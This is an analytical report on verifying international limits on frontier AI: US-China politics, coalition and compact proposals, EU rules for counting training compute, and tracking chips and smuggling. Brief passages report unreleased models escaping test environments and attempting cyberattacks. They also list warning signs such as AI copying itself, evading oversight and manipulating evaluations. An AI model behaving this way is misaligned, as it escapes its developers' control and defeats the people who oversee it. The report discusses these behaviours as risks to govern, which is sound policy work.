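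This check would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Automating research would make detection harder by leaving fewer human experts who might talk. Scher is unsure whether states could verify the restrictions. His list shows that research is easier to detect than sceptics suggest, but it offers no reliable protection against a capable government that hides both its chips and its researchers.

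### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

President Trump objects to a slowdown because of competition with China, not because of these technical problems. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson supported "some guardrails" but also warned against losing the lead to China.

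Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report, cites Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the US debate wanted to contain China's AI development and preserve US dominance. These experts were not speaking for the Chinese government. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Beijing is pursuing its own form of AI governance, but this does not establish whether it would accept a verified limit on frontier training.

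Trump's argument works best against a slowdown by the United States alone. If inspectors could confirm that China had stopped too, American restraint would not help China catch up. But the two countries would still disagree about where to stop. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, which the Chinese experts suspect is what the United States wants. The MIRI limit is far below existing models and would remove much of that lead. Verification can't resolve this conflict, and Daley notes that a country expecting a decisive, lasting lead would have little reason to accept even monitoring.

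### Impossible, or too expensive?

Sceptics who say that a treaty cannot be verified may mean that no adequate method exists, or that states would not accept the methods that do. At present, inspectors cannot find every cluster of eight chips, and no test can establish the most a model can do. A treaty could work despite these limits only if its members tolerated some small violations.

For declared data centres, the main obstacle to verification is the risk a state takes by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have watched every suspicious site in Iraq continuously for a small fraction of the war's cost, but that Saddam would have had to risk his own survival to allow it. After the First World War, Allied inspectors successfully monitored disarmament in defeated Germany, which had little choice, but Britain would not accept such inspections itself.

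States can also make checking easier by giving up civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, both civilian and military, and perhaps checked the ban without inspectors. The economic cost might have been too high. The MIRI draft makes a similar trade-off by requiring owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check. Its restrictions on research would also have political drawbacks, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the monitoring for repression.

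Verification can become less intrusive. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but later reached a similar deal because satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. States can also use a neutral inspector if they trust it, but the CIA infiltrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq. Daley proposes that rivals start testing AI monitoring methods together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists worked together in this way on monitoring nuclear tests, but they took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

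What a state will accept in a treaty also depends on how dangerous it thinks having no treaty would be. McNamara supported a test ban despite imperfect inspections because he believed the United States would face a greater risk without one. Trump, who says people warning about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen", has much less reason to open American data centres to Chinese inspectors.

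## The case for starting with common rules among willing states

People who favour partial agreements doubt that rivals will soon open their data centres to one another, so they look for rules that don't require such access. Willing states could use the same threshold to decide which models need scrutiny, run the same evaluations, and report serious incidents. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. Its examples are civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where institutions grew out of narrow measures.

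### Why smaller agreements need less checking

Under the MIRI draft, a state gives up the chance to build a stronger model, so a single secret training run by its rival could leave it far behind. A state that promises to test its models before release can keep building them, so it loses little if a rival skips a test or hides an incident. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating is smaller, so the parties need less openness to deter it. Each government could check its own companies and share the results without letting foreign inspectors see code, data or chips. The other governments would have to take those results largely on trust, which is safe only while little depends on them.

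Governments can also revise common standards faster than treaty law, and rules for AI will probably need frequent changes. The Council of Europe's convention still lacked the ratifications it needed two years after it opened for signature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, draws on the company's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. He warns that a fixed list of requirements can easily direct 95% of the compliance effort at things that matter very little and miss some of the biggest risks. But flexibility also lets a government weaken or drop a rule as easily as it adopted it.

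Partial agreements would also give states practice with the measurements that a later treaty would need. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) explain that companies first have to agree on what counts as slower development. This could mean limits on what models can do, on how developers use computing power, or on how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones. Companies then need a way to check compliance, and Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Governments also have to write the standard into law before they can extend it to other countries. States that had spent some years running the same tests and comparing results could begin treaty talks with definitions they had already tried.

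The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a protocol that a core group of states could adopt first and that would eventually apply to every country. The protocol would ban AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until developers can make it safe enough. It could also create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint research laboratory and a way to settle disputes.

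### Open coalitions

Proposals for partial agreements differ most on who may join. An open coalition admits any state that adopts the common rules, including rivals, while a closed coalition chooses members partly for their political alignment and withholds some benefits from non-members.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes an open Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. It launched its report, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), in Geneva on 6 July, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened there. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) summarises the group's argument that countries as different as the United States, China, India and Brazil are already adopting similar safeguards against four extreme risks: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of human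 control over highly autonomous systems. The compact would build on this overlap by setting minimum safeguards, without a central regulator.

According to GCSP, the compact would have three main parts. Models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would get closer scrutiny if they also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Even the lower end of this range, where scrutiny would begin, is a hundred times the MIRI limit, above which training must stop. States would review the range as algorithms improved. Developers would test these models for dangerous abilities before release. Governments would keep some tests secret, while scientists would standardise others for open use across borders. Companies would promptly report serious incidents under a shared definition, which might include theft of model weights, loss of control, and harmful cyberattacks that a model carried out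 on its own.

It is less clear how many risks the compact would cover. ICT4Peace describes safeguards against two "ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. In GCSP's article, Sundeep Waslekar, the report's principal author, applies the thresholds to all four risks. A compact limited to the two dangers would probably be easier to negotiate, because the United States and China disagree about how far a government may control information and would struggle to agree on a definition of manipulation.

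States without frontier models would have a role too. *The Essential Convergence* observes that most existing rules apply to the supply side, the companies that build and provide AI. It adds "demand-side governance", in which countries use their markets, public purchasing, infrastructure, investment and energy supplies to influence how companies deploy AI. For example, a government could refuse to buy a model that had not passed the common tests. It would need the test results but not access to the data centre where the developer trained the model.

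The evidence for convergence is weaker than the report's title implies. GCSP's examples include a discussion draft in the US Congress, a voluntary American scheme that gives the government early access to models, and frameworks from a Chinese laboratory and an Emirati company. These show that people in several countries have similar worries, but none of them creates an obligation between states.

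Testing before release also misses dangers that arise earlier. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. A developer could follow a rule about release and still have such an accident.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a broader system, centred on the United Nations and open to all countries. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the programme behind the report. Zeng was also one of the report's fourteen writers, who came from the conference and four research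 institutions in Beijing. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and European universities, but nobody from an American AI developer.

Unlike the compact, this framework goes well beyond extreme risks to cover unequal access to AI, ordinary misuse, and the representation of poorer countries in making the rules. The wider scope may attract more states, but it gives negotiators more to disagree about. The report also criticises export controls, arguing that they have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and that zero-sum thinking leaves less room for cooperation.

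### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Export controls are central to Amodei's proposal. In the June essay, he calls for a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another against hostile uses of AI and share its economic benefits, for instance by aligning their rules for approving new drugs.

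They would also coordinate their safety rules. For the United States, Amodei wants mandatory independent testing of models above a compute threshold, with government power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those three risks. This list differs from the Strategic Foresight Group's four categories, which include manipulation but not automated research. If other members adopted compatible rules, companies would duplicate less work and regulators could learn from one another.

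The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less closely aligned states that were willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, so China, the main rival, would need to change how it governs as well as how it tests models. Although China could join in principle, these conditions would keep it out for the foreseeable future.

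Amodei's later essays give that rival a larger role. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

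In the essay, Amodei also says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" democracies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could let China dominate democracies militarily. In a CBS interview, however, he said he thought the United States and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons.

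*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) asks the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". It rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei also thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports three bills on chip controls.

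After a summit in Washington in September, the White House said that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment. Amodei welcomed the agreement, which needed no coalition. The channel requires no inspections and leaves both sides free to train whatever they like, which probably explains why they could agree on it while still competing over chips.

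Critics disagree about what is wrong with Amodei's plan. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that the November essay says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a slowdown that lasts only as long as the lead would be too short. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States needs to keep pace with China but warns that if the American lead became overwhelming, Chinese leaders might think they were running out of time and act before it became permanent.

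Chip controls could nevertheless give the United States something to bargain with. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Amodei's June essay proposes offering chips to states that join the coalition, but the November essay would keep the controls in place while seeking China's cooperation on safety. That would give China little reward for making a safety agreement without fully joining the coalition.

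### Wagman's agreed brakes

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes setting aside the two countries' disagreements about privacy, censorship and military uses. Neither country benefits from AI that can copy itself, evade oversight, speed up the development of its own successors or enable a biological or cyber catastrophe. Wagman wants the two governments to agree in advance on warning signs that a developer is approaching such abilities, and on what should happen when those signs appear.

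The warning signs could include rapid growth in research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, an unusual jump in computing power, or changes that make it harder to see what a system is doing. If the agreed signs showed danger growing faster than the safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached the dangerous ability. Governments might find this easier to sign than a permanent limit, because they would give up little until the warning signs appeared.

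An agreement to slow AI development if safeguards fell behind would be harder to check than a common rule on incident reports, because a government would need information from inside a developer to know how much research AI was doing there. Wagman says that embedded evaluators could supply some of that information, but that they would not by themselves tell the US government what China was doing. Once a slowdown began, each side would also be as tempted to continue secretly as under a comprehensive treaty. Someone would also have to judge whether safeguards were falling behind, and two rivals could easily disagree about that.

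Wagman does not expect perfect verification, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that states are better off complying. Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, raising the value of the deal in the earlier example from 10 to 20 would lower the share of failed attempts that the other state must detect from about 63% to about 19%. Two rivals could therefore rely on weaker monitoring if both had more to lose, though they would still have to agree on the reward or penalty.

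### Can a closed coalition see the risk?

Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that Amodei's June proposal would fail on both verification and legitimacy. A coalition can inspect its own members' laboratories, but the danger may lie in a country it has excluded, and a state is unlikely to comply with rules it had no part in writing. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and many developing countries would be among the most exposed because they have weak health systems and poor cyber defences. In Ryan's reading, Amodei mentions those countries only as recipients of benefits.

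Ryan cites as a precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan acknowledges that the collapse of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 counts against this precedent, but sees it as a reason to start designing verification early. Ryan proposes a UN General Assembly process on frontier AI verification, in which the most exposed states would have a central role in setting standards for tests and reports. An obvious obstacle is that the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

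The best defense of a coalition is that controlling chips can partly make up for not seeing what outsiders do. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. A state with fewer chips can do less in secret, even if it refuses inspectors. A small group with shared values can also agree on rules sooner than the whole UN, and the benefits of membership would give other countries a reason to adopt those rules. Members can still make separate agreements with rivals, as in Amodei's third step and the incident channel.

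This answers Ryan better on verification than on legitimacy. Denying chips to outsiders limits what they can do only while smuggling and domestic production stay small, and the coalition would have no inspectors to warn it when either grows. On legitimacy, Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but later members would still have to meet standards the founders wrote.

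### What would count as success

The Strategic Foresight Group's compact would succeed if the major powers adopted its minimum safeguards and prevented the worst outcomes, even if they kept competing over chips and markets. It does not require them to slow down or to trust a central authority.

Amodei would like every country to join the coalition, but if some regimes remained committed to repression, he would want democracies to stay strong enough to contain and outcompete them. The coalition could achieve that second goal without any rival accepting a common rule, and so without bringing a comprehensive treaty any closer. The pacing essays add another test, which is whether developers slow down enough for safety work to catch up while democracies keep their lead.

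Wagman would judge the agreement a success if, when a warning sign appeared, both countries slowed down because neither expected to gain by cheating. In its report, the World Internet Conference seeks widely accepted standards under the United Nations, with countries at every level of development taking part. Ryan would go further and authorize a body outside any single coalition's control to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

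## Can training compute be defined and counted?

The MIRI draft, the Strategic Foresight Group's compact and the independent testing that Amodei wants for American models all depend on a threshold measured in FLOP. States that adopted any of these proposals would have to agree on how to count FLOP. Two honest engineers can count the same model's training differently, and near a threshold the difference can decide whether the rule applies.

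The European Union has already had to write detailed counting rules because its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The rules, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

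### The standard estimate

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. The 6 comes from two steps that training repeats. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6.

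For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The engineer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second that achieves 40% of that speed performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 20,000 of these chips, the example run would take about 87 days.

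The two methods usually give similar answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two figures in a pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It suggests that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A large gap between the figures would prompt questions, but a dishonest developer could falsify both.

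Rival states would probably prefer the hardware method because it reveals less. To use the formula, an inspector needs the sizes of the model and its training data, which developers guard closely. Figures on chips and running time are usually less sensitive. However, the hardware method cannot distinguish training from other work on the same chips. The inspector also needs the numerical precision, because chips typically run twice as fast when they store each number in half as many bits. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

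Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters at a time, its training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the original figure. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. The Commission reaches the same result by asking for the operations the training actually involves. This counts the computation correctly, but it means a FLOP threshold does not limit a model's size.

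### Reinforcement learning

The 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the example covers only pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of data. Developers then usually improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. If this takes another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP would prohibit the model only if it covered both stages.

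Negotiators would also have to decide which parts of reinforcement learning to count. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, which take 2 operations per parameter for each token, while training on it takes 6. If the developer discards half of the attempts and trains on the rest, it uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for generation and 3 × 10^25 for training. A rule that counted only the operations used to update the parameters would put the total at 9 × 10^25, just under the limit.

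Some systems use nearly all their training compute to generate attempts to learn from. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

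The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This appears to include the attempts, and would put the example at 1.1 × 10^26. But for a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, developers count only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July. The guidelines therefore contain two definitions that would give different totals for the same model.

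Developers may also leave out some work that supports training. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments that only inform the researchers, and the training of separate models that score the main model's attempts.

Under the guidelines, a developer must estimate the total compute before a large training run begins and keep checking it afterwards. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^26 without misreporting. This margin matters little in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings extra paperwork and testing. But under a treaty that banned runs above 10^26, rivals would have to decide whether to treat such a run as a violation.

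### Learning from other models

A developer can also train a model on synthetic data, which other models have generated. If the data is private, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any output the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer reduce its total by publishing the data.

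Erben and colleagues would leave reusable synthetic data out of the count altogether and treat it like text written by people. They point out that one dataset can draw on 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. They acknowledge that the AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a parent model. The Commission does not count the parent's training compute toward the new model's total. A parent trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore pass on much of its ability to a model whose total is far below the threshold. The parent's compute would be hard to count fairly, because the developer may not know the figure and nobody can say what share of its ability the parent has passed on.

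A treaty would prohibit training a new parent model above the limit, but developers could still distil models that existed before the treaty or came from a state outside it. This would be a particular problem for the MIRI draft, because dozens of existing models exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission and its outside experts also have different rules, both reasonable, for counting the compute of models made by combining others. Suppose a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, because combining models adds less ability than the summed compute suggests. They accept that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission tells developers to include the compute used to train the weights they combine, which appears to give 10^26 FLOP, ten times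 as much.

### Changes after release

When a developer releases a model just below a compute threshold and later trains it past that threshold, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, so compute from later training is added to the earlier total.

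When another firm makes the changes, it normally takes on a developer's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models in the higher-risk category.

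The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It admits that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, but modifications below it can still matter. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. That was a gain on one narrow test, but a firm could also make a narrow improvement in a dangerous skill.

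*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes using changes in a model's behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. This could catch important modifications that take little compute, but states would have to agree on behavioural tests as well as on how to count compute.

The one-third rule decides which company is responsible in a market, and would work badly as a treaty limit. One firm could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another could add 2.5 × 10^25. The total would exceed 10^26, even though the first firm stayed below that threshold and the second added only 28% of the original compute. Negotiators could prevent this by writing the limit to count all the compute used to produce the final parameters, whoever supplied it. Every firm would then need a reliable record of the training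 earlier firms had done.

### Compute spent when the model is used

Developers can improve a model's answers without further training by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Both methods use more inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that existing thresholds ignore it. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference compute on each answer.

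Erben and colleagues exclude inference from the training total because it happens after the model has left the developer, but they would count inference that forms part of training, as in AlphaGo Zero. This division makes sense for a regulator dealing with companies, but a state that complied with a treaty's training limit could still get better results by using more of its chips on each task.

Inference is also hard to police. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself.

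### Why a fixed threshold ages

As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold allows stronger models. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI used, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Recent estimates suggest that this rate may be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' results on many tests with their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, which would reduce 10^26 FLOP to about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. For frontier models alone, the estimate is ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40, and the ninefold rate would reduce 10^26 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^24 over the same period.

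These rates are averages, and progress may not be steady or equal for models of every size. One estimate was that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. Later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the gain was only 20-fold for very small models, trained with about 10^16 FLOP. Much of the progress at larger scales came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A single yearly rate could therefore mislead negotiators, who could not predict the next change of that kind.

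The right adjustment also depends on the purpose of the threshold. Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, because 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A treaty meant to keep AI below a fixed level of ability would instead have to lower its threshold over time.

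A threshold that keeps pace with the largest training runs soon diverges from one that tracks a fixed level of ability. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the first threshold would rise from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the second would fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24, about 900 times lower than the first, and violations would be harder to detect at that level. States that agreed on 10^26 at the outset could later disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

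Updating the threshold is also a political problem. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, contains no formula for doing so. Negotiators could write a yearly reduction into a treaty, but they would be guessing at the rate. They could also limit "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for algorithmic efficiency. Measuring that efficiency at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive, according to Erben and colleagues, and developers would have to reveal methods they now keep secret.

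### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics of compute thresholds argue that even a perfect count would measure the wrong thing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler co-wrote, calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but relatively easy to measure, and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

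Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, rejected the approach the same year in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Thresholds that count only training compute also don't account for better data or the techniques developers apply after training. Hooker saw no clear scientific justification for 10^25 or 10^26, and expected fixed numbers to become outdated quickly.

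Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, accept much of this. They reply that the threshold does not have to catch everything, because the Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can also try to show that the model is not among the most capable. Like MIRI, they still prefer compute to tests of ability because a developer can estimate compute before training begins.

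Models released since 2024 have mostly strengthened Hooker's case against relying on a compute threshold alone. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the frontier with less than a third of the training compute set by the EU threshold. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, gained much stronger reasoning from a later training stage that took roughly 20% of its compute. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, sign of a model's risk.

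The filter still has some use because developers have tended to put efficiency gains into larger runs instead of cutting their spending. But the advice to keep raising the threshold is based partly on the view that training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving. Erben and colleagues say their approach could fail if algorithms improve faster than compute grows. That may already be happening if efficiency is now improving sixfold a year while the largest runs grow fivefold, but both figures are too uncertain to tell.

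The filter argument supports partial agreements more than it supports a ban. Under the Strategic Foresight Group's compact, a state that set the threshold slightly wrong would test some harmless models and miss a few that needed testing, and it could correct the mistake later. The MIRI draft prohibits any run above its limit, so the high-stakes decision depends on the number alone. MIRI defends this on the grounds that a test may come too late, but that is a reason to set the limit very low, which would also prohibit many harmless models.

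## Can hidden chips be found and declared chips checked?

Inspectors can count only the computation done on chips they know about, however carefully negotiators define a FLOP. They therefore have to look for chips that a state has not declared. They also have to check that the state is using its declared chips as it claims, without learning its secrets.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to detect an unauthorised training run or data centre. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or no access to the suspected state. Others, such as inspections, need its permission, and the rest depend on rules about the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), first published in November 2024, goes into more detail.

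By 2026, one source listed up to a hundred verification measures. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they mostly recommended variants of the same measures and did not cover how well these would work as sites got smaller. They split the problem into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that owners have hidden, and monitoring the chips inspectors know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

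### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track, because very few companies can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip to a declared data centre and halt any factory they could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new chips today. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

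Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which covers only sites that researchers can confirm from public sources, accounts for 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the remaining owners and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

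States may have reasons to keep chips off a register. Barnett warns that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect, and that governments may refuse to register chips in military data centres. Even a state that declared all its chips would have trouble proving it, because rivals could not easily check its military sites.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Several servers in different places would narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that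 could support this.

This method can't find a chip that never replies. A treaty would have to treat silence as a warning sign, or require chips to stop working when they can't confirm their location. Many governments would object to the latter if another country controlled the system. American policymakers are nevertheless increasingly interested in location checks as a way to enforce export controls, according to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

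### Smuggled chips

American export controls offer the best practical evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

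Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method started with the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave about 530,000.

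For the other calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave about 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the results of the two methods, with weights, to get its final estimate. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same period, well within Epoch AI's range.

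These figures suggest that MIRI may have been too optimistic when it guessed that inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, since Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling into China alone is higher. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, because selling them is legal inside China. If China joined a treaty, the government could order owners to register them. It could also deliberately leave some out, and foreign sales records would often not expose the omission. A single network of 66,000 H100s, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half weeks at the speed MIRI used to set its 16-chip limit.

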